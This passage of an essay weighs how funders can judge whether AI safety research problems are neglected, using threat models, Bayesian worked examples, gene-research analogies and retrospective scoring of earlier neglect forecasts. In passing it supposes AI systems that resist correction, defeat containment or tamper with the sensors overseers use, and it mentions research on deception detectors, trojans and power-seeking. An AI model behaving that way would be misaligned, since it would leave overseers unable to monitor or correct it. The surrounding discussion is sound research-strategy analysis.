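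That post reported no known AI safety researchers working on the second problem, and a later correction added that someone had given a talk about it. The table of 13 problems can't show this gap because it puts six agendas in a single row for corrigibility. The correction shows how easily one person can miss existing work. With little effort, a funder could publish a supposed gap and ask who is already working on it.

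Researchers may also leave a cell empty because they think the problem is too hard, which is a reason for caution even when the problem is clearly stated.

### The same research under two threat models

Which cells matter depends on how the analyst expects AI to fail. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes corrigibility as a safety net meant to let developers test and correct AI systems whose other goals might be wrong. The post argues that corrigibility is an especially hard goal to train, and that it gets harder as AI systems become smarter. Under this threat model, six loosely related agendas are alarmingly few. Success at making today's models obedient is also weak evidence that the safety net will work, because it has to work for much smarter models in unfamiliar situations.

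A commenter on the same post disagreed. According to earlier writing on corrigibility, researchers would need to have solved the shutdown problem by the time AI reached a certain level of ability. The commenter thought Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had reached that level, yet agents built on such models mostly had other problems. On this view, research on those other problems is more urgent, and a lack of corrigibility theorists matters little.

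The commenter's evidence counts against the predicted threshold, but it can't show how a much more capable model would behave, so the problem could still appear later.

The value of adding a researcher to a field depends on how manageable smarter models will be, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 5 researchers work on corrigibility and 25 on AI control. If smarter models will resist correction and defeat attempts to contain them, solving corrigibility is worth 100 units and solving control 10. If models will stay manageable enough for monitoring to work, corrigibility is worth 5 and control 100. If the two problems are equally tractable, the relative value of one more researcher is importance divided by headcount. That researcher would be worth 50 times as much in corrigibility as in control in the first case, but 4 times as much in control in the second.

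| | Corrigibility | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter models resist correction | 100 ÷ 5 = 20 | 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 |
| Monitoring works | 5 ÷ 5 = 1 | 100 ÷ 25 = 4 |

A funder who is sure of either threat model has an easy choice. An unsure funder can weight the two rows by the probability of each threat model, and corrigibility then ranks higher if the first model has more than about a 13 per cent chance of being right. But if corrigibility is only a tenth as tractable as control, that threshold rises to about 71 per cent. More accurate headcounts would help little with this choice.

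A list of problems also reflects its writer's threat model. A comment on *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect an AI catastrophe, quotes another researcher's remark that every overview of AI safety reflects what its author considers important. This applies to Dalrymple's list, which he wrote to explain his own proposal. Three of its 13 problems concern pivotal processes. An analyst who doesn't expect anyone to need a pivotal process could reasonably drop at least two of the three, including the only one with no agendas.

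A funder can reduce this dependence by repeating the analysis with lists from people who disagree. *Methodology* names 18 other maps and reviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus and the UK's Alignment Project. A problem that is thinly covered whichever list the funder uses is a better candidate than one that appears on only one list. But some lists will miss the same problems, especially lists that aim to express broad agreement, as the Singapore Consensus does.

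## Why few people may be working on a problem

Counting the people, money and papers in an area can show a funder that there is little of each, but not why. A low headcount is not evidence that a problem is important, although funders may be tempted to treat it that way and grant applicants have good reason to encourage them. The 1/n rule multiplies importance and tractability by a factor based on headcount, so the funder still has to estimate both separately. If anything, a low headcount suggests that a problem is less important or less tractable, because researchers look for problems that matter and that they can make progress on.

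There are at least six possible explanations for a low headcount:

| Why few people work on it | What a funder would expect to find | Would one more researcher help? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers overlooked it | people in the field haven't heard of it, or assumed someone else was doing it | probably |
| It is intractable for now | people know the problem but can't say how they would start | rarely |
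| It matters little | people can explain why a solution wouldn't reduce the risk | no |
| Researchers tried it and gave up | lapsed grants, unfinished papers, former researchers | depends on why they stopped |
| It is hard to publish | people think about it in their spare time and work on something else | yes, if someone will pay for years without papers |
| It needs access that few people have | outsiders want to work on it and can't | only if they get the access |

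Several of these reasons can apply to the same problem. For example, someone who wants to study how a leading company's model changes during training needs the company's permission, and may not be allowed to publish the results.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a low headcount should change a funder's mind. Suppose that before counting anyone, the funder gives a problem a 20 per cent chance of being overlooked, tractable and important enough to fund, a 40 per cent chance of being intractable, and a 40 per cent chance of being unimportant. The funder then finds the equivalent of ten or fewer people working on it full-time. Researchers usually find good problems, so a problem of the first kind would have a 30 per cent chance of a headcount this low. The chance would be 80 per cent for an intractable problem and 90 per cent for an unimportant one.

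By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is overlooked and tractable is now

> (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 8 per cent

The low headcount has cut the chance by more than half. But suppose the funder also learns that the work falls between neuroscience and machine learning, that no department or company hires people for it, and that there is no record of a failed attempt. The funder puts the probability of finding all this at 0.5 if the problem is overlooked and tractable, and at 0.1 in each of the other cases. The chance becomes

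> (0.06 × 0.5) ÷ (0.06 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.098 ≈ 31 per cent

| | Overlooked and tractable | Intractable | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before counting | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After finding few researchers | 8% | 43% | 49% |
| After finding a barrier and no failed attempts | 31% | 33% | 37% |

When few people work on a problem, finding a hiring barrier makes it less likely that the problem is intractable, because the barrier explains the low headcount on its own. An intractable problem would have few researchers even without a barrier, so finding a barrier as well would be more of a coincidence.

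The lack of failed attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, since people rarely write them up. If the funder raises the second probability for an intractable problem from 0.1 to 0.3 to allow for this, the final chance falls from 31 to 19 per cent.

Even an 8 per cent chance that an agenda is sound may be enough to justify a grant. Under the 1/n rule, a grant to a ten-person agenda is worth ten times as much as a grant to a hundred-person one, if both are sound. Taking the value of a grant to the larger agenda as 1 if it is sound, a grant to the smaller agenda has an expected value of 0.8. If the funder gives the larger agenda a 50 per cent chance of being sound, a grant to it has an expected value of only 0.5.

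### Good problems in a young field

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.3, which is based on the assumption that the field has already found most of its good problems. AE Studio argued in 2023 that it hasn't, because the range of plausible alignment research is vast and the field is so young that researchers have properly explored only a small part of it. Today's main agendas may be better than their close variants but worse than something nobody has tried.

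The headcounts give this some support. McAleese's 600 technical FTEs, divided among Arb Research's roughly 70 agendas, come to fewer than nine each, so a good and well-known problem could easily have ten people or fewer. If the probability of so few people is 0.7 rather than 0.3, the low headcount reduces the chance that the problem is overlooked and tractable only slightly, from 20 to 17 per cent. The barrier then raises it to 51 per cent.

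In a young field, a funder can learn very little from a low headcount. It isn't a reason to favour the problem, and would be one only if good problems were short of researchers more often than bad ones.

AE Studio's solution was to make many small bets, and it listed ten ideas. If each idea had an independent 8 per cent chance of being good, the chance that at least one was good would be 57 per cent. The chances are probably not independent, though, since one organisation chose all ten.

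One of AE Studio's ideas was to work out how the brain produces empathy and other prosocial behaviour, and to build something similar into AI. AE Studio also offered two guesses about why alignment researchers had neglected this idea. The first was that people might confuse learning from neuroscience with assuming that advanced AI will resemble a brain. The second was that researchers trained in mathematics and computer science may encounter little cognitive science, which a funder can check by looking at what safety researchers studied. AE Studio isn't neutral, though, because three of its ten ideas relied on brain–computer interfaces, which it was already developing.

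A programme that spreads its staff over many ideas can also leave too few people on each. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that AE Studio's programme has 15 full-time-equivalent staff, which would be 1.5 per idea if they were split evenly over ten ideas.

### Researchers who choose easy problems

A field can also know about an important problem and avoid it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks they work on easy problems instead of the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

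He explains this partly by who stays in the field. In his example, a new researcher, Alice, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep funding him. Funders can see Bob's progress, but nobody can easily measure whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, regardless of how much those problems matter.

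Wentworth also thinks that people flinch away from hard problems. Carol, another invented researcher, realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, perhaps by saying that her work is only meant for near-term systems.

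If Wentworth is right, the fact that few people work on a hard problem is weak evidence about its importance, but it is still evidence that the problem is hard. In his example, Alice leaves the problem because she has no way forward, and Wentworth agrees with her judgement. If a funder sees one researcher after another leave for this reason, that is roughly what they would expect to see if the problem were intractable.

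He replies that tractability depends on who is working on the problem. He believes that people with about the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc often find approaches to problems on which the field's usual recruits make no progress. On this view, the funder should worry less about how many people already work on a problem and more about whom it can hire, because the right recruit might add a lot even where the next typical one would add almost nothing.

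The weakness in Wentworth's argument is that he assumes most of the field is looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. A later reviewer replied that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Theorists also disagree about which problems are central, so someone who picks a problem for its difficulty may spend years on one that doesn't matter.

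Important problems might also have few researchers because they are hard to understand, as Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system if they can see that such a problem is unsolved, but they may well allow it if they don't understand the problem. Dai therefore thinks working on illegible problems is more valuable. Researchers and funders are likely to miss illegible problems too, which leaves those problems neglected.

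This would make problems that get little work more likely to be important, but only if leaders really do wait for solutions to the problems they understand. A commenter doubted that they do, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". The same commenter wanted people to publish lists of neglected alignment problems, but suspected that many entries would be "neglected for good reason". A funder can't use illegibility to tell those entries from the important ones, because a confused problem is also hard to explain.

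### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa argues that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. If this holds for AI alignment, it would limit how badly a funder could go wrong. His baseline is a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved when effort doubles. At the bottom of his range, each doubling adds only about 1 per cent to the chance of a solution, so reaching 10 per cent takes ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effort. Kwa would expect that much effort to give much better odds than 10 per cent, even for starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

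A funder can apply this to a particular problem. If ten people have worked on it for two years, they have put in 20 researcher-years. The funder can then ask whether 20,000 researcher-years, about 33 years of work by the whole technical field at its present size, would have at least a 10 per cent chance of solving it. If so, the problem is at most ten times less tractable than Kwa's baseline, and having a tenth as many researchers as a problem at that baseline would make up for the difference.

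The argument assumes logarithmic returns, which some problems don't have. Kwa's own exception is a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. A reader gave the opposite example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one at the start of the pandemic, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

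Kwa also excludes problems that may be impossible to solve or that nobody knows how to attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to begin.

These exceptions are important here because a problem that nobody can attack will usually have very few researchers. One commenter on Kwa's post argued that, for this reason, the hundredfold range does not hold when a problem receives almost no resources. The commenter had considered adaptation to extreme heat as an area for grants but rejected it because there seemed to be no organisations to fund. Another commenter cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that there was no promising way to attack the core alignment problem.

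Past failures should also lower the estimate. In the comments, readers discussed a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and tried every method the pupil knows. One reader thought it reasonable to give the pupil less than a 1 per cent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, which is below the range Kwa would expect for a problem he knew nothing about. His range is therefore a fair starting point for an untried problem with a plausible plan of attack, but a much weaker guide to a problem that several good people have already left.

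### When one more researcher is worth more in a larger area

A problem can be tractable even if one extra person would add little. Suppose a project needs eight people, some to train models with hidden aims and others to look for those aims, and would then produce 1,000 units of good a year. A three-person agenda couldn't run this project even with a fourth person. If one more researcher on an established thirty-person agenda would add 100 units, a funder who can pay for only one should choose the larger agenda. A funder who can pay for five should choose the smaller one, where together they would add 1,000 units, compared with at most 500 on the larger.

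Suppose progress grows in proportion to nᵃ, where n is the number of researchers. One more researcher then adds an amount proportional to a × nᵃ⁻¹. If two agendas are identical except that one has 100 researchers and the other has 10, an extra researcher adds 10ᵃ⁻¹ times as much progress to the larger agenda as to the smaller one.

| Returns to effort | a | Gain in the larger agenda ÷ gain in the smaller |
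|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | approaches 0 | 0.1 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Increasing | 1.3 | 2 |

An extra researcher is worth more in the larger agenda whenever a is above 1. That can't continue forever, because no more than 100 per cent of a problem can be solved, but it might hold while a group is still acquiring the skills and equipment it needs.

Shared tools can have a similar effect even under logarithmic returns. Suppose an agenda has 20 researchers who have each written their own software and never released it. A newcomer spends nine months of the first year rebuilding it and three months on useful research. Another agenda has 60 researchers and good public tools, and a newcomer there does eleven months of useful research. With equal importance and tractability, their first-year contributions are proportional to

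> smaller agenda: (3 ÷ 12) ÷ 20 ≈ 0.0125
>
> larger agenda: (11 ÷ 12) ÷ 60 ≈ 0.0153

At first, the newcomer does about 20 per cent more good in the larger agenda. By the second year, when the newcomer's software works, they again do much more good in the smaller one. The best grant might be to pay one of the 20 researchers to clean up and publish their code.

A large headcount brings these benefits only if people build on each other's work. In theoretical areas, a strong newcomer often starts a new line of research, so 20 such people work more like 20 separate researchers than one team.

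### Evidence from understudied genes

Geneticists can study the causes of neglect much more rigorously than alignment researchers can, because they have a list of human genes and some independent signs of which ones matter. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) pointed out that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature about them, and asked whether the cause was researchers' habits or something unusual about the genes.

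Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that both played a part. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes and trained a statistical model to predict how many papers each gene had. For genes held back from training, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64. Just 15 features, including the gene's length and how abundant its products are in the body, were enough for a correlation of 0.61. Biologists had already suspected all 15 of affecting how easily a gene could be studied with older methods, which looks a lot like Wentworth's streetlight.

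Past research also influenced which genes biologists studied. The 16 per cent of genes they had reported on by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of papers on related genes in other species to the model, the correlation rose to 0.87.

Attention did partly follow importance. The most studied genes were about three to five times more likely than little-studied ones to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in genetic surveys, so a lack of papers was some evidence that a gene didn't matter. But the most studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least studied, much more than the difference in importance would suggest. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, yet nobody followed it up until shortly before the study.

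Many neglected genes were also ready to study. Some 27 per cent had never had a full publication to themselves, but for 83 per cent of those, existing data could help someone plan an experiment. Biologists once had a good reason to avoid many of these genes, and they kept avoiding them after that reason no longer applied.

Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which biologists drop understudied genes. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them, mostly well-known ones. The biologists had detected the obscure genes but left them out when they chose which results to highlight. Later papers that cited these studies also focused mostly on well-known genes.

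Fear of choosing an unpopular topic may partly explain why few researchers study some genes, although that fear seems out of date. Since 2001, papers that focus on less-studied genes have tended to get more citations than papers on popular ones. The availability of shared tools may matter more. Richardson and colleagues tested 45 proposed influences on which genes authors highlight and found that 33 were associated with the choice. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a public catalogue offered a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene. They interpret this cautiously because laboratories may make plasmids for the genes they already study.

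The pattern appeared again in COVID-19 research, a new field. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that researchers had ignored genes that genome-wide data linked to the disease, unless those genes were well studied before the pandemic. It was too early to say how important each gene was.

Alignment has no agreed list of problems and no independent measure of which ones matter, so a funder can't use the gene studies to estimate what share of small agendas are good. But biologists far outnumber alignment researchers and still neglected promising genes for decades, which is a reason not to set the probability of 0.3 much lower, even for an older and larger field. The studies also suggest checking when researchers last tried a problem. Experiments may now be possible on a question that needed more capable models than existed in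 2020, and perhaps nobody has gone back to it.

### Testing the explanations

The easiest test is to look for earlier attempts. Arb Research's review has a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive and a separate list of groups with no public output that year. According to *Methodology*, the reviewers asked people from most of these agendas whether they had missed any work. The review uses only public information, so a funder should also ask other grantmakers what they have funded and what resulted. For each attempt, it helps to know who tried, how long they spent and what models and tools they had. If two students spent a summer on a problem in 2019 without solving it, that is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Grantmakers could make these records much better by requiring every failed project to publish a short account.

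The funder should then ask the people who left why they did. "I couldn't find anywhere to start" suggests that the problem is intractable. "I stopped believing that it would help" suggests that it is unimportant, and the funder should ask what changed their mind. "My grant ran out" or "I couldn't get access to the model" suggests a barrier that money or an agreement with a company might remove. People don't always know or admit their real reasons, and Wentworth's Carol would give a respectable reason. It also helps to ask what would bring them back, because someone who says they left for lack of money but turns down a funded post probably had another reason.

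If the problem still looks promising, the funder can pay for a small pilot. Before it starts, the funder and the researchers should write down what result would justify more money and when they will stop if they don't get it. For the problem that falls between neuroscience and machine learning, they might agree to stop after six months unless the new training method makes a model deceive people less often on a test that an outsider chose. The target has to involve the hard part of the problem, or the pilot will reward work that avoids it.

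Suppose such a pilot has a 60 per cent chance of success if the problem is tractable and 10 per cent if it isn't, and that progress is equally easy whether or not the problem is important. In the worked example, success would raise the chance that the problem is overlooked, tractable and worth funding from 31 per cent to only 42 per cent, because the pilot doesn't test importance, which the funder has to judge from a threat model.

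The pilot is much more informative if the funder has already ruled out that the problem is unimportant. The chance then starts at 48 per cent, rises to 85 per cent after a success and falls to 29 per cent after a failure.

A short pilot is a poor test of whether a slow theoretical problem is tractable. If six months of work has a 20 per cent chance of visible progress on a tractable problem and a 5 per cent chance on an intractable one, a failed pilot lowers the probability that the problem is tractable only from 48 to 44 per cent. A funder who stopped there would be giving up on almost no evidence. It would make more sense to judge the research plan carefully at the start and, if it holds up, fund several years of work.

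## How past judgments of neglect turned out

Researchers have published lists of neglected AI safety problems since at least 2020, so a funder can now check some of them. The results give a rough idea of how far to trust new lists.

### How to score an old claim

Someone who calls a problem neglected usually means that few people work on it and that more people would do a lot of good. A funder can test these claims by asking whether effort was low at the time, whether it grew afterwards, and whether the added work produced useful results.

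Growth only means something in comparison with the whole field. Stephen McAleese's headcount of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so an agenda that went from five people to ten over those years merely kept pace. A simple correction is

> relative growth = (agenda's later size ÷ earlier size) ÷ (field's later size ÷ earlier size)

An agenda that went from 5 people to 20 while the field doubled has a relative growth of 4 ÷ 2 = 2.

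The third question is much harder to answer. People may join an agenda because it is fashionable or because a company pays them to, so neither growth nor a long list of papers is evidence of value. A fairer test is whether people outside the agenda use its results, or whether its methods beat a simpler alternative at a task that matters for safety. If nobody took up the problem, the claim about value remains untested.

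### Critch's forecasts for 2030

In 2020, Critch gave each of ten research areas a neglect score out of ten for 2015, 2020 and 2030. Only the 2030 scores are forecasts, since he gave the 2015 scores with hindsight and the 2020 scores were his view at the time. The last column of the table gives each area's closest match in the 2025 edition of Arb Research's annual review.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 | Closest agendas in 2025, with FTEs |
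|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | agent foundations (no figure), tiling agents (1–10), natural abstractions (1–10) |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | mostly outside the review's scope |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 14 agendas (384–934, with overlaps) |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | aligning to the social contract (5–10) |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 | mild optimisation (10–50) |
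| Human–robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 | assistance games (no figure) |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | theory (10) and tools (10–15) for aligning multiple AIs |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | mostly outside the review's scope |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 | reinforcement learning safety (20–70) |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | iterative alignment (over 500) |

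Critch scored how much technical progress was missing, which headcounts don't measure. Still, a steep fall in his score should coincide with a lot of new effort, since progress rarely happens without it.

For interpretability, he forecast a fall of four points, the joint largest. Effort did grow a great deal, and few people would now call the area short of researchers. All ten interpretability groups in McAleese's list date from 2021 or later, and groups that started in 2024 account for 57 of the 122 FTEs. These figures exaggerate the growth somewhat, because researchers had published on interpretability well before 2020 and the list puts all of Anthropic's technical safety staff in this category.

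Critch expected companies to pay for much of the work on interpretability, because understanding their own systems would help them develop products faster. If his neglect score for the field fell steadily from 6 to 2, it would have been 4 in 2025. The evidence is much less encouraging about the value of the work, meaning whether interpretability has made a comparable share of the progress it needs.

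He was also right that preference learning would have plenty of people working on it. But a score of 0 also means that the area will have made all the technical progress it needs, which looks doubtful. Arb Research lists *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* among the critiques of iterative alignment, where most preference learning now happens.

Critch never thought that this progress would reduce existential risk much, and gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He compared his worry about it to one he'd had in 2011, when a presentation by the AI researcher Andrew Ng convinced him that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research. This time he expected alignment to take off in the 2020s and 2030s and create a need for work on how large numbers of people and AI systems can live together. The growth he predicted has happened, but headcounts don't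 measure whether it did more harm than good.

He expected agent foundations to remain the most neglected area, and it has. In 2020 he thought that academic work on it had hardly grown in five years and didn't expect that to change. He credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with about half of the world's progress, but its agent foundations group closed in 2024, according to McAleese. That group had about 10 full-time-equivalent staff, and the three groups still active have 8 in total, so effort has probably fallen. The value of agent foundations is still unknown. Most of its results are definitions and theorems whose main use, if they have one, would be in designing later systems.

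Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems that interact with one another. Critch forecast a score of 0 because competing agents give each other increasingly hard problems to practice on, which makes the method attractive for improving AI in general. He did not expect the field to become more concerned with society. His forecast may well be right for the field as a whole.

The part that deals with safety is still small. Arb Research lists nine people under tools for aligning multiple AIs, and seven of them, including Critch, are also listed under the theory agenda. Because of this overlap, the two agendas together may have little more than 15 FTEs. A funder who saw only "0 out of 10" could easily have skipped a problem that was still short of people.

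Critch expected side-effect minimisation to stay neglected because the law does too little about harms that no single party causes. The area does seem to have stayed small, but perhaps because researchers moved to other work. Alex Turner co-wrote one of the four papers that Critch recommended on the subject. In 2025, Arb Research listed him under hyperstition studies and inoculation prompting, which prompts a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. If the people who know an area best prefer other work, a funder should find out why before paying others to replace them.

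Critch gave two sets of scores for human–robot interaction. The table has the first, which reflects his wish for nearly all AI researchers to move into the area. He suggested the second set, 4, 3 and 2, for readers who wanted to have a large influence on a small field, because human–robot interaction was already fairly big. Few people who make such lists explain this clearly what they mean by neglect.

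### The case of sparse autoencoders

The growth of interpretability gives the best available test of whether more effort brought more value, because much of it went into one method. A single neuron in a language model may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

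> activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero

Each d is a pattern of activity called a feature. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept, such as deception, so that they can tell which concepts a model is using by checking which features are active.

Sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), succeeded in attracting effort. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on it full-time, and describes its funders as "everyone, roughly". Arb lists 44 outputs from sparse coding for the year, more than for any other interpretability agenda.

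In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. A method can produce features that look meaningful to a person but help little with downstream tasks, which are practical jobs such as detecting harmful requests. Poor results on these tasks are a much better reason to cut back research on a method than a fall in the number of papers.

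Other researchers raised more basic doubts. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so the features depend on the SAE's training run as well as on the model. According to another critique listed by Arb Research, SAEs can also find meaningful-looking features in a network whose weights are still random. Such a network has learned nothing, so the features SAEs find in trained models may not reflect what those models learned.

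SAEs still have defenders. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov reported that SAEs are good for steering a model's behaviour if researchers select the right features. Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues found that SAEs can improve unlearning. Belrose and Paulo, with Stepan Shabalin, found that transcoders, a related tool, did better than SAEs. A post titled *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* probably describes the mood fairly well. Most of these uses are narrower than the original hope of splitting a model's activity into its basic parts and reading off any sign of deception.

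Smith's colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, kept working on interpretability and went on to argue for a pragmatic kind that uses lighter tools. A headcount of interpretability researchers would not have shown this change, because the same people were still working in the same area.

Interpretability may still have been a good choice in 2020. A growing field will try some methods that disappoint, and a clear negative result can save other teams years of work. But a funder who correctly judged interpretability neglected then could still have paid for dozens of people to work on a method that a leading team later set aside.

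### The ratings of 2022

In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Three dots for neglectedness meant a problem was highly neglected. The table lists some of their ratings beside the closest agendas in 2025.

| Problem | Neglect | Reason they gave | Closest agendas in 2025, with FTEs |
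|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | a handful of people | behaviour alignment theory (1–10) |
| Honest AI | 3 | a new area | lie detectors (10–50), extracting latent knowledge (20–40) |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | a handful of people | model values (30) |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | few researchers | theory (10) and tools (10–15) for aligning multiple AIs |
| Defence against cyberattacks | 3 | security researchers lacked computing power | outside the review's scope |
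| Trojans (hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger) | 2 | a five-year-old field with much left to do | data poisoning defence (5–20) |
| Transparency | 1 | a large community with many funders | 14 interpretability agendas (384–934, with overlaps) |

Hendrycks and Woodside usually judged whether a problem was neglected by the number of people working on it. But they compared citations for anomaly detection (spotting unusual inputs or events), and for cyberdefence they cited a shortage of computing power. Such a shortage may be a good reason to fund researchers, but it doesn't show that few people work on the problem.

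Their best forecast was about honest AI, which aims to build models that say only what they believe. They expected it to become less neglected soon because it was easy to convince other machine learning researchers of the idea's value. By 2025, two research agendas on honest AI had at least 10 and 20 FTEs, though the agendas share some papers and probably some people.

It is less clear whether the new work on honesty is useful. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside reported the criticism that researchers were goading models into lying in contrived situations. The lie detectors of 2025 face a similar objection. Arb Research notes that it is hard to tell strategic deception from a low-level reflex, or to know whether a model playing a liar intends to deceive anyone. Smith, Nanda and Bilal Chughtai wrote a paper on why deception detectors are difficult to evaluate.

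Power-averseness, which means getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need, still has very few researchers. Hendrycks and Woodside expected this because they thought that seeking power would become a better strategy as models improved, and that companies and armies would have little use for a system that avoids it. They were right that few people would work on the problem, but too little work has followed to test their claim that such work would be valuable. The same seems to be true of having AI do moral philosophy, which they said no one was working on.

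Research on moral decision-making did grow, partly through Hendrycks's own work. Arb Research lists him and several of his co-authors under the agenda on model values, which aims to study and control the values that models develop. He took his own advice, but an agenda's growth is better evidence when people with no connection to the original claim join, because they have less reason to want the claim to be true.

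Hendrycks and Woodside judged transparency less neglected than Critch had two years earlier, when he scored interpretability 6 out of 10 for neglect. But Critch was asking how much progress was missing, while Hendrycks and Woodside looked at people and money, including tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They also counted research they considered bad, such as nearly all work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to affect a model's answer. Transparency would have looked much more neglected to a funder who gave that research a low relevance weight.

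They also gave transparency one dot for tractability, because the field had struggled to find a solid approach. As an example, they said researchers had not managed to use transparency tools to find special functions that somebody else had hidden in a model. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since run tests of this kind, so the field has at least started to measure its progress toward that goal. The trouble with SAEs suggests that the low rating was not unreasonable.

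### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio listed ten neglected ideas in 2023. The one that has most clearly lasted is building something like human empathy into AI, which led to a method called self-other overlap. Researchers train a model so that its internal activity when it reasons about itself becomes more similar to its activity when it reasons about others. They hope this will make the model less likely to deceive people, because deception depends on the model treating itself and others differently.

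Arb Research's review lists two papers on self-other overlap, both by Marc Carauleanu and colleagues. The first is in the entry for AE Studio's programme. The second, on reducing deception in language models at scale, is under character training, which OpenAI and Anthropic also work on. This placement only reflects how the reviewers classified the paper, so it is at most a weak sign that a neglected idea is joining the mainstream. A better sign would be a team unconnected to AE Studio repeating the result, or a company using the method in a product.

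AE Studio was probably right that few people were working on the idea, and that still seems true. Its programme has an estimated 15 FTEs, and Arb Research names no funder other than AE Studio. Of the other two papers in the programme's entry, one is about the mathematics of how language models process text and the other is about models that report subjective experience. Neither concerns brain–computer interfaces, which three of the original ten ideas relied on.

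The programme looks for methods with a "negative alignment tax", meaning that they make a model more capable as well as safer. This makes the claim about value easier to test than most, because companies would have a commercial reason to adopt a method with both effects, even without a grant, and it shouldn't stay neglected for long. A lack of adoption after two years is only weak evidence against the claim, since companies may not have noticed or tried the method. A lack of adoption after five or six years would be strong evidence against it.

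### A projection of the whole field

In 2022 McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his count of technical safety researchers, with growth of 28 per cent a year. Extended to 2025, the curve gives 484 FTEs. He later counted 620, so the projection was 22 per cent too low, or 19 per cent too low against the rounded total of 600 he gives in the same post.

That is a good result for such a simple model, but it owes something to luck. At 28 per cent a year, a figure of 484 in 2025 implies about 231 in 2022, yet McAleese had counted 277 that year. If the curve had started from his actual count, it would have reached

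> 277 × 1.28³ ≈ 581

Most of the error therefore came from a poor fit at the start.

The list of organisations also changed. About 118 of the 620 FTEs belong to groups that existed by 2022 but were missing from the first list, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety and David Bau's interpretability group. Without them, the 2025 count would be about 500, very close to the projection. But the first list had an entry of 80 for independent researchers, students and others outside the named organisations, which the second lacks. Adding a similar entry to the second list would move the count away from the projection again. The two lists differ too much for comparing them to be a real test of the growth rate.

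Between the two counts, McAleese anticipated part of the problem in a comment on *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*. He suspected that the number of safety researchers had grown faster in academia than in new effective altruism organisations. If so, he said, the true total could be much higher than his model's estimate.

McAleese's method would be far less accurate for a single agenda. All three evaluation groups in McAleese's list date from 2023, and they now have 100 FTEs. A forecast made in 2022 would have had no such group to fit a curve to.

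### What the lists left out

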